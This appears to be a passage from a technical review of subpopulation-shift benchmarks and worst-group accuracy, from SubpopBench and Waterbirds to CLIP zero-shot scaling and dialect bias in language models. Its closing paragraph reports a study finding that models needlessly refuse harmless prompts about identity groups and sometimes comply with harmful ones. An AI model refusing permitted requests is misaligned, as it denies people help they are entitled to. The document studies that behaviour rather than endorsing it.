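The verdict on ImageNetBG is probably right, although one of the numbers behind it looks wrong. In the SubpopBench results with group labels, standard training scored 88.4% on average and 81.0% on its worst class. With nine classes of equal size and one of them 7.4 points below the mean, the standard deviation across classes must be at least 2.6 points, four times the published 0.65. Even 2.6 would be well below the next lowest figure in the table. But Bell and colleagues name no cut-off, and they count a spread across methods of 2.2 points as a failure while counting MetaShift's 3.0 as a pass.

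The case against MultiNLI is weaker. It easily meets the first two requirements and fails only because its agreement with other benchmarks does not depend on the difference in K. Most of those benchmarks are image datasets and use a ResNet, whereas MultiNLI is text and uses BERT. Bell and colleagues themselves state, when choosing methods, that K values from the two kinds of network are not comparable. CivilComments is the only other text benchmark in the table, and one comparison cannot establish a trend.

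The high figures for Waterbirds and Citybirds are also partly due to the design. Citybirds has the same birds and group sizes as Waterbirds, so the two were almost bound to agree and to have similar values of K.

Low agreement does not prove that a benchmark is badly made. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied a similar test to 56 benchmarks for AI models. Rankings agreed consistently among benchmarks of the same capability, but correlations among benchmarks for refusal, safety detection or bias were often close to zero or negative. The paper does not treat this as evidence of poor construction, because a concept such as bias may have several separate parts. Resistance to subpopulation shift may also have several parts, and the four kinds of shift in SubpopBench are one way to divide it.

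### How much of the conflict is noise

The NICO++ scores are too noisy to support a ranking. As explained earlier, scores such as 33.3% must come from pairs of class and setting with fewer than the intended 50 test pictures. The test set has 517 fewer pictures than it would with 50 per pair, so at least 11 of the 360 pairs must have fewer than 50.

The published averages show how coarse the scores are. Without group labels, 15 of the 17 methods have averages and error margins that fit three runs, each scoring exactly 25.0%, 30.0%, 33.3% or 40.0%. (This requires the published margins to be standard errors, although Yang and colleagues call them standard deviations.) For example, JTT's 30.6% fits runs of 25.0%, 33.3% and 33.3%, and in a group of 12 pictures, 25.0% and 33.3% are one picture apart. The 35.0% for standard training fits runs of 25.0%, 40.0% and 40.0%. If those were the runs, changing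 the random seed moved the score by 15 points, more than the 13 points between the best and worst methods. A good deal of the 5.8-point spread that Bell and colleagues cite as evidence of real differences on NICO++ must therefore be due to chance.

DFR's poor result on NICO++ nevertheless seems to be real. Yang and colleagues also ran DFR on 11 networks that differed in design or pretraining. Its worst-group accuracy on NICO++ averaged 22.5% with group labels and 34.0% without them. Labels lowered accuracy for ten of the networks and made no difference for the other. This is likely because DFR with labels balances its data over hundreds of groups, some with only a handful of validation images, which leaves too little data to fit a final layer for 60 classes. Waterbirds has only four groups, so it doesn't have this problem.

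The conflict disappears when DFR balances classes instead. In the SubpopBench results without group labels, DFR was the best method on both Waterbirds (89.0%) and NICO++ (38.0%). Across the 17 methods in those results, the correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.39, but it drops to −0.12 when DFR is excluded. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero, so these data are not enough to show whether the two benchmarks agree.

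Agreement between Waterbirds and CelebA is also weak mainly because of one method. The published scores of 19 methods with group labels have a correlation of 0.38 between the two benchmarks. MMD, which tries to make the distribution of features the same in every group, reached 83.9% on Waterbirds but only 24.4% on CelebA. Leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.70. DFR was the best method on both benchmarks.

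The top ranks changed when Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, following the same procedure. LISA had the highest score on Waterbirds (87.0%), where DFR had previously led with 91.0%. On NICO++, the highest score went to focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies well. Its average of 37.8% is consistent with runs of 33.3%, 40.0% and 40.0%. Claims that the best method on one benchmark is nearly the worst on another rely on the least stable part of a ranking.

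### Other reasons for rankings to change

Some disagreement between benchmarks would remain even with perfect measurements, because whether a method beats standard training on a dataset can depend on how the training examples are divided into groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) applied group DRO and resampling to the same datasets with different groupings. Some groupings raised worst-group accuracy above that of standard training, while others lowered it.

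How clearly a task separates methods can also depend on the amount of training data. In an experiment with coloured digits, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compared standard training with an ideal model that saw the digits in grey. With 500 training examples, the ideal model was 82% accurate on the shifted data, against 69% for standard training. With 2,000, the gap was 3 points (93% against 90%). The paper also suggests why success on Waterbirds and CelebA may not carry over elsewhere. The spurious attributes in these two datasets are simple and change strongly between groups, which suits methods that use group labels. Subtler shifts that involve many features at once do not meet the conditions of the paper's theory.

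*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) removes one such difference by resampling six text datasets, including MultiNLI and CivilComments, so that the attribute is equally informative about the class in all six training sets. It then varies the link between the attribute and the class in the test data.

Many benchmarks outside SubpopBench may not test spurious correlations. If a shift breaks a correlation that models rely on, the models that exploit it most should do well on the original data and badly on the shifted data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen and three co-authors, 2025) audited leading datasets and found that in most of them, models with higher accuracy on the original data were also more accurate on the shifted data. It concludes that these datasets contain no harmful change in a spurious correlation, so they cannot show whether a method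 resists one. Requiring a benchmark to contain such a change is close to requiring that standard training fail on it.

However, averaging over the shifted data can produce the same pattern. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used test sets for subsets in which the relation reverses. Some of the subsets they found made up more than half of the shifted data.

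### Choosing a method for a new dataset

People choosing a method for a new dataset usually pick the one with the best average over all benchmarks. Bell and colleagues propose averaging only over valid benchmarks or, better, calculating K for the new dataset and using the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. They tested this by treating each benchmark in turn as the new dataset.

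They also used Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, as a more realistic case. The model has to recognise 42 kinds of object, and the groups are geographic regions. The benchmark closest to Dollar Street was NICO++. In the table, resampling means drawing examples from every group equally often, and class-balanced loss is a form of reweighting that gives larger groups less additional weight.

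| Worst-group accuracy | Best on all benchmarks (group DRO) | Best on valid benchmarks (resampling) | Best on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% (class-balanced loss) |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% (reweighting) |
| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% (LISA) |
| Colored MNIST | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% (LISA) |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% (LISA) |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% (resampling) |
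| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% (reweighting) |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% (focal loss) |
| Mean | 71.5% | 72.3% | 71.8% |

Bell and colleagues report that choosing a method based on the closest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets. One of the five was a tie, on NICO++, and three of the four outright wins were by less than half a point. On CelebA the margin was 0.2 points, which is less than the effect of classifying one more photograph of a blond man correctly in a single run. On MetaShift this approach scored 7.7 points lower than resampling. Using resampling on all eight datasets would have been slightly better on average, but that comparison favours resampling because Bell and colleagues had selected it partly on these same datasets.

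Dollar Street was not used in the selection, and the three approaches finished there in the order that Bell and colleagues predicted. But they were only 0.6 points apart, and the recommendation of focal loss came from its narrow lead on NICO++. More usefully, Bell and colleagues conclude from Dollar Street's low K that spurious correlation does not seem to be the main cause of poor accuracy outside Western countries, so methods designed to counter it may be the wrong remedy.

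Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, used a trained model to choose methods for a dataset, instead of relying on the closest benchmark. They resampled CelebA into 720 small tasks that differed in size, class proportions and strength of correlation, and ran five methods on each. They then trained a small network to predict, from a description of the dataset alone, which methods would score within five points of the best. The table gives average worst-group accuracy on unseen tasks, using features from a pretrained ResNet-18. Logit adjustment changes the loss so that rare groups get a wider margin.

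| | CelebA tasks | MetaShift tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Always standard training | 42.2% | 52.9% |
| Always group DRO | 47.5% | 55.0% |
| Always oversampling small groups | 47.6% | 54.9% |
| Always logit adjustment | 46.9% | 59.5% |
| Always subsampling large groups | 50.2% | 59.9% |
| Learned choice | 52.3% | 61.0% |
| Best method for each task | 55.1% | 63.6% |

The learned choice carried over from CelebA to MetaShift, which suggests that the rules are not specific to pictures of faces. A version that looked up the most similar earlier tasks, much as Bell and colleagues do with benchmarks, reached 50.7% on CelebA, barely better than always subsampling. But the learned choice itself beat subsampling by only one or two points. All methods ran with fixed settings, so tuning might narrow the differences further.

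Jiang and Teney extracted rules simple enough to use by hand. For severe shifts, subsampling suits datasets that are not too small, and logit adjustment suits those with few examples. Group DRO needs both a fairly large shift and plenty of data. For mild shifts, standard training or oversampling is best. These rules come from tasks with two classes and two attribute values, so they may not hold for a dataset like NICO++.

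Both approaches assume that someone has labelled the groups, or can estimate them well. A developer with such labels can usually train a few of the methods that need less computation and compare their worst-group accuracy on validation data, which is more direct. Calculating K already requires training two models, and last-layer retraining adds little computation.

There is no reliable substitute for labels from the new setting. Several algorithms are designed to predict a model's accuracy on new data from its outputs alone. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that they fail on datasets whose groups are defined by both class and attribute, when the two have a strong spurious correlation. Such algorithms worked reasonably well when each group was a single class of pictures, with average rank correlations between predicted and actual performance of 0.64 to 0.79. A model that relies on a misleading background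 may be just as confident when it is wrong, so its outputs reveal little about its errors.

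## Worst-group accuracy of large pretrained models

Most published worst-group scores come from networks trained on the benchmark's own training set. Many users now take a model pretrained on billions of captioned pictures or web pages and apply it without further training. Waterbirds and CelebA can still test such a model, but the scores mean something different.

Nobody has counted the images of waterbirds on land in a web-scale pretraining dataset, so their share is unknown, and they may not be a minority group. A group that is missing from a benchmark's training set may also be common on the web. For example, pretrained networks had already been trained on the breeds that BREEDS withheld. The pretraining dataset may even contain the benchmark's test images.

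The model has also never learned the correlation that the benchmark's designers built in. If it mistakes a duck in a forest for a landbird, that is probably because ducks mostly appear near water in web photographs too. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* that a skewed training set is useful for checking whether training picks up a correlation, but not for checking a model that is already trained.

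A pretrained model that is not trained further can be tested on every labelled picture. Testing on all 1,749 blond men in CelebA, instead of the usual 180, would cut the standard error at 89% accuracy from 2.3 percentage points to 0.7.

### Classifying pictures with captions

Image-text models such as CLIP consist of two networks, one for pictures and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption end up close together in a shared space. Using one as a classifier without further training is called zero-shot classification, and it takes four steps:

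1. Write a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird".
2. Convert each caption into a vector with the text network.
3. Convert the picture into a vector with the image network.
4. Choose the class whose caption has the highest cosine similarity to the picture. For vectors of length 1, this is the dot product.

If x is the picture's vector and w and l are the vectors of the two captions, the answer is "waterbird" when

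x · (w − l) > 0.

A zero-shot classifier is a linear last layer whose weights come from the wording of the captions instead of from training examples. If a duck adds 0.02 to the score for "waterbird" over "landbird" and the forest behind it subtracts 0.03, the prediction is "landbird", even though the model has recognised the duck correctly. The word "waterbird" may make this worse, because a caption that contains "water" is probably closer to pictures of lakes.

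The wording of the captions also sets the threshold between the classes. If a caption lies slightly closer to every picture, the model assigns more pictures to its class, which raises accuracy on that class's groups and lowers it on the others. Worst-group accuracy can therefore change a great deal even if the image network stays the same.

*BiPrompt* (2026) reports a zero-shot average accuracy of 83.7% on Waterbirds for one large version of CLIP, and its published gains imply a worst-group accuracy of 32.9%. Adjusting both the captions and the pictures raised the two figures to 88.4% and 60.1%. Another method, TIE*, uses captions of the background alone to estimate which setting a picture shows, then removes that setting's component from the picture's vector. Its results could depend on the word used for the background, so *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot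 VLMs* (2026) tests several wordings written by GPT-4, including "forest", "mountain" and "terrain" for land.

Choosing the wording with the best worst-group accuracy requires group labels, just as in ordinary model selection. *SAGE*, a 2025 paper unrelated to the image-generation method of the same name, instead picks the single caption template with the highest "separation score". It reports average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and their harmonic mean. For the unadjusted CLIP model above, the harmonic mean would be 47.2%, much closer to its worst-group accuracy than to its average accuracy.

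### Whether larger image-text models do better

In July 2026, Sarridis and colleagues published zero-shot results for 194 public image-text models. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, and their 24 training datasets range from 13 million to 12.8 billion samples. The researchers measured accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which has one misleading attribute, and on UrbanCars, which has two.

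The UrbanCars captions describe the cars by type, such as "sedan" or "pickup", and avoid the words "urban" and "country" to keep the background out. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
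| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | | 0.68 | 0.27 |

ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83.0% and 85.0% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

Large models often differ from small ones in training data as well as size, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within 11 sets that shared a model family, training data, image resolution and patch size (the size of the squares the network cuts a picture into). The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of the 26 possible pairs, by 2.6 points on average. But its worst-group accuracy was 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars.

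The evidence is weak for the claim in the paper's summary that scaling reduces UrbanCars accuracy. The larger model did better in 12 pairs and worse in 13, with changes from −48 to +35 points. The average fall also comes entirely from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, whose nine pairs had an average change of −14.9 points. The average change in the other 17 pairs was +1.5 points.

Swings of 40 points are too large to be sampling error. Most UrbanCars scores are multiples of 0.4, which suggests about 250 pictures per group and a standard error of about 3 points. A shift in the threshold between the two sets of captions could produce swings this large. When the study replaced its captions with the 80 templates normally used for ImageNet, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19, a statistically significant correlation for 194 models. The absence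 of a relation with size therefore depends on how the captions are worded.

The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 on pictures where both the background and the second object matched the car, and 0.16 where both were misleading. The correlations between training data size and accuracy were almost equal for the two groups (0.53 and 0.54). Larger models apparently gain most where the context helps, but the correlation is still positive where it misleads, so there is no sign that they get worse there.

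Sarridis and colleagues conclude that the quality of training data deserves as much attention as scale. They point out that models trained on the filtered DFNDR-2B dataset averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. They attribute the gap to filtering alone, but the two averages cover different kinds of network. DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B make a closer comparison, because DataComp-1B was filtered from the same source that CommonPool-1B came from. Models trained on either dataset averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, but on CelebA the average was 81.1% with DataComp-1B and 52.7% with CommonPool-1B.

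Similarly, part of the correlation between data size and worst-group accuracy comes from models trained on so little data that they recognise almost nothing. Those trained on 13 million samples averaged 3.8% on ImageNet and 21.2% on the worst UrbanCars group. Among the largest datasets, average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars fell from 62.0% with CommonPool-1B to 60.8% with CommonPool-12.8B.

The best models have high zero-shot worst-group accuracy. One SigLIP model reached 89.2% on CelebA, about the same as group DRO's 88.9% in 2019, and 86.4% on UrbanCars, where a ResNet-50 with standard training had scored 20.0%. This model was chosen as the best of 194 on the test data, so its scores probably overstate its accuracy a little, but models trained on the filtered DFN-5B collection averaged 86.2% on CelebA with very little variation.

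### Pretraining data in fine-tuned networks

In 2023, Yang and colleagues found with SubpopBench that larger and more varied pretraining data raised worst-group accuracy. They fine-tuned each network on the benchmark, so these are not zero-shot results. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for vision transformers, with group labels available.

| Pretraining data | Standard training | Last layer refitted (DFR) |
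|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, 1.2 million labelled pictures | 51.2% | 80.4% |
| ImageNet-21K, 14 million labelled pictures | 69.9% | 87.2% |
| SWAG, 3.6 billion pictures with hashtags | 82.7% | 87.5% |
| OpenAI's CLIP data, 400 million captioned pictures | 40.4% | 78.2% |
| LAION-2B, 2.3 billion captioned pictures | 39.6% | 75.5% |

The first three rows support the finding, but the last two do not, because encoders pretrained on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images scored below one pretrained on 1.2 million labelled images. Pretraining a ResNet on ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet-1K also lowered its Waterbirds score, from 76.5% to 74.5%. The kind of pretraining therefore matters at least as much as the amount, and the 2023 result gives little reason to expect that more captioned data will help.

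Both studies found that pretraining data has a large effect on worst-group accuracy. Their conclusions about captioned data differ mainly because one fine-tunes the model and the other uses it zero-shot. In the Waterbirds training set, the background predicts the correct label for 95% of the birds, so a network can learn that shortcut during fine-tuning even if it did not have it before. Zero-shot use avoids this but leaves the model with any shortcuts it learned from web data.

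Nearly all published comparisons of group DRO, JTT, reweighting and model selection used a ResNet-50 or BERT trained on the benchmark, and so did the studies of whether benchmarks agree. Park and colleagues still used both networks in 2025, and *UNMASK* (2026) still trains classifiers on CivilComments. Findings about early stopping, strong weight penalties, or the best way to balance training examples do not directly apply when a pretrained model is used without further training. Even among fine-tuned networks, the findings depend on the architecture. In SubpopBench, standard training on CivilComments gave a worst-group accuracy of 66.2% with BERT and 14.7% with GPT-2, an early model of the type used in today's chatbots.

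The finding most likely to carry over to other models is that a network's features contain more information than its final layer uses. Refitting the last layer nearly doubled the scores of both caption-trained encoders in the table. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a similar result for another version of CLIP, which reached 88.9% on the worst group of Waterbirds with AFR, a method that also refits the last layer. For any model, worst-group accuracy is subject to sampling error and depends on which groups are listed.

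### Waterbirds and CelebA for multimodal language models

Multimodal language models accept pictures and answer in words, so one can ask them whether a picture shows a waterbird. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) tested 12 models this way in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They report accuracy separately for the half of each data set where the misleading attribute points to the right class and the half where it points to the wrong class. Eight of the models are shown here.

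| Attribute right → wrong | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| VLM-R1 | 93% → 29% | 85% → 89% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93% → 34% | 91% → 88% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11B | 97% → 49% | 94% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 98% → 85% | 92% → 90% |
| o4-mini | 96% → 85% | 93% → 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% → 86% | 81% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 90% | 92% → 87% |

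Waterbirds clearly separated the models of early 2025. The smallest scored below chance on mismatched birds, while the strongest lost 7 to 13 points. The best score was already 90%, so the benchmark probably has little room left to separate the strongest models of late 2026, though it can still reveal weaknesses in small ones.

CelebA hardly separated the 12 models. Eleven scored between 82% and 90% on the harder half, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 72-billion-parameter one. The hair-colour labels are unreliable, which may account for much of the remaining error.

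Neither column gives worst-group accuracy, because each half combines two groups. The harder half of CelebA contains blond men and non-blond women. If the sample followed the test set's proportions, blond men would make up 1.8% of that half, and a model could misclassify all of them and still score 98% on it. On Waterbirds, the score for the harder half is an upper limit on worst-group accuracy.

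Balasubramanian and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to evaluate the models' written reasoning. On Waterbirds, it classified 41% to 94% of cases as openly relying on the background. On CelebA, it classified at most 1% as openly relying on gender, although many models mentioned gender. Reading a model's explanations therefore cannot replace measuring each group's accuracy.

### A benchmark built from a model's own errors

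Yang, Lee and colleagues built the SpuriVerse benchmark from model errors rather than a chosen attribute. They ran GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures and collected its 11,225 errors. GPT-4o itself classified 1,717 of these as caused by a spurious correlation, and human reviewers agreed in 194 of those cases. In one example, an umbrella leads a model to answer that it is raining when the picture shows the sun shining.

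For each of the 194, they generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models lost 30 or more points of accuracy when the feature was present. The next table gives accuracy on the original questions, on the generated pictures with the misleading feature, and on ordinary questions from the same sources.

| | Original questions | Generated pictures | Ordinary questions |
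|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models in the study scored worse than random guessing on the original questions, partly because the questions were selected as ones GPT-4o got wrong, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes. The generated pictures are a fairer test, but the 30-point filter is loose. With ten pictures of each kind, 30 points is a difference of three pictures. A model that was right half the time with or without the feature would pass about 13% of the time by chance, and at least one of three such models would pass about a third of the time. The ordinary questions also differ in content, so the gap in the last two columns is not due to the misleading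 features alone.

Telling GPT-4o to look out for misleading features raised its accuracy on the generated pictures from 42.9% to 58.1% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by two points. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. After a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on generated pictures for some of the correlations, its accuracy on original questions about the other correlations rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Yang, Lee and colleagues infer that models get some ordinary questions right by relying on shortcuts. Another explanation is that the obvious answer was always wrong in the fine-tuning data, so the model learned to avoid obvious answers.

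A spurious correlation can also enter after pretraining. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) varied the share of spurious examples in the data used to adapt text-only Llama models. With DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, accuracy on one instruction-following task fell from 40.1% to 37.1% when that share rose from 10% to 90%. The examples in a prompt can contain a spurious correlation too. *BiasICL* (2025) varies how often the examples for each demographic group have a positive label, then measures how much a model's predictions for the groups diverge.

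### Groups defined by language, dialect and topic

For language models, a group is often a kind of user or question. Accuracy per group still works if every question has one right answer. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page reports scores for its current Claude models on a test in 42 languages, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. On an earlier version with fewer languages, the relative scores of five older models ranged from 92.4% to 96.8% for Hindi and from 52.7% to 80.3% for Yoruba. A lower English score raises these ratios, a weakness they share with relative accuracy on BREEDS. Some questions also require knowledge of a particular country or culture, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model understands the language poorly.

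Topics are also convenient groups, but low accuracy on the worst topic is hard to interpret. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, has 14,042 questions on 57 subjects, an average of about 246 per subject. If a model's true accuracy were 90% on every subject, its lowest measured score would be around 86% by chance. Subjects also differ in difficulty, so the one with the lowest score may just have the hardest questions.

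Dialects allow a better comparison because the same question can be asked in each of them. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used a program to rewrite questions in six varieties of English and tested three fairly small models. It reports accuracy losses of up to 20%, counting only questions that the model had answered correctly in standard American English. The table shows how much this restriction changes the measured loss for Singaporean English on MMLU.

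| | Change on all rewritten questions | Change on questions first answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.0 points | −21.6 points |
| Mistral 7B | −2.8 points | −10.1 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | −2.8 points | −11.2 points |

Gemma 2B scored 34.1% on both forms, not far above guessing. Many of its correct answers were probably lucky, so any change of wording would turn some of them into errors and some errors into correct answers. The first column is the better estimate of the harm, but it can still mislead when the questions differ between groups. GPT-4o-mini appears to lose the most accuracy on Chicano English (6.1 points), but the program changed only 6,772 questions for that dialect, compared with more than 11,600 for Singaporean English, and those 6,772 may have been harder to begin with.

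A model can also be equally accurate on two groups and still treat them differently. For example, a model that labels the sentiment of 100 messages, each written in two dialects, could be right on 80 in both dialects and still give different labels to 15 or more of the pairs. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that labels differed for 15% to 53% of pairs across six open models. To check whether faulty translation was the cause, the study translated each message into standard English and back, and kept only cases where the model's label stayed the same. For Gemma 3, agreement between dialects rose only from 84.9% to 86.6%, so translation errors explain little of the disagreement.

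### When there is no single right answer

A single accuracy per group is not enough to evaluate a model that writes free-form text. In the same study, all six models favoured continuations in standard English even when the preceding text was in African American English. Such a continuation may be fluent and factually correct, but it replaces the user's way of writing. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) therefore separately scores how often replies to 100 excerpts of real conversation use features of the dialect, how varied the replies are, and whether they suit the conversation.

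Groups may also disagree about the right answer. If 60% of one group and 40% of another find a comment offensive, no single label matches the majority view in both. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) instead compares the whole distribution of a model's labels with that of each group. Across 23 open models, the labels were closest to those of white, college-educated annotators. Adding a demographic profile to the prompt moved the models' labels closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups.

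In other tests, the right response is to decline to answer. *Melange* (2026) adapts questions about social stereotypes to pictures and tests 23 open multimodal models. Their fairness scores were 0.291 lower on average with pictures than with text alone. The models identified the depicted attributes 90% to 95% of the time, so they failed by answering when they should have abstained rather than by misreading the pictures.

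Evaluations of requests that might be harmful need at least two error rates per group, one for complying when the model should refuse and one for refusing when it should comply. A model that refused everything would never make the first error but would refuse every harmless request. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found both errors, with needless refusals of harmless prompts about prominent identity groups and weaker protection for people with disabilities. The highest rate of harmful compliance was 8.99%, for prompts about mental disability given to Airavata, one of the smaller and regionally specialised models. Raw refusal rates would have made these patterns harder to see, because some groups appear more often in the toxic prompts and others in the harmless ones.
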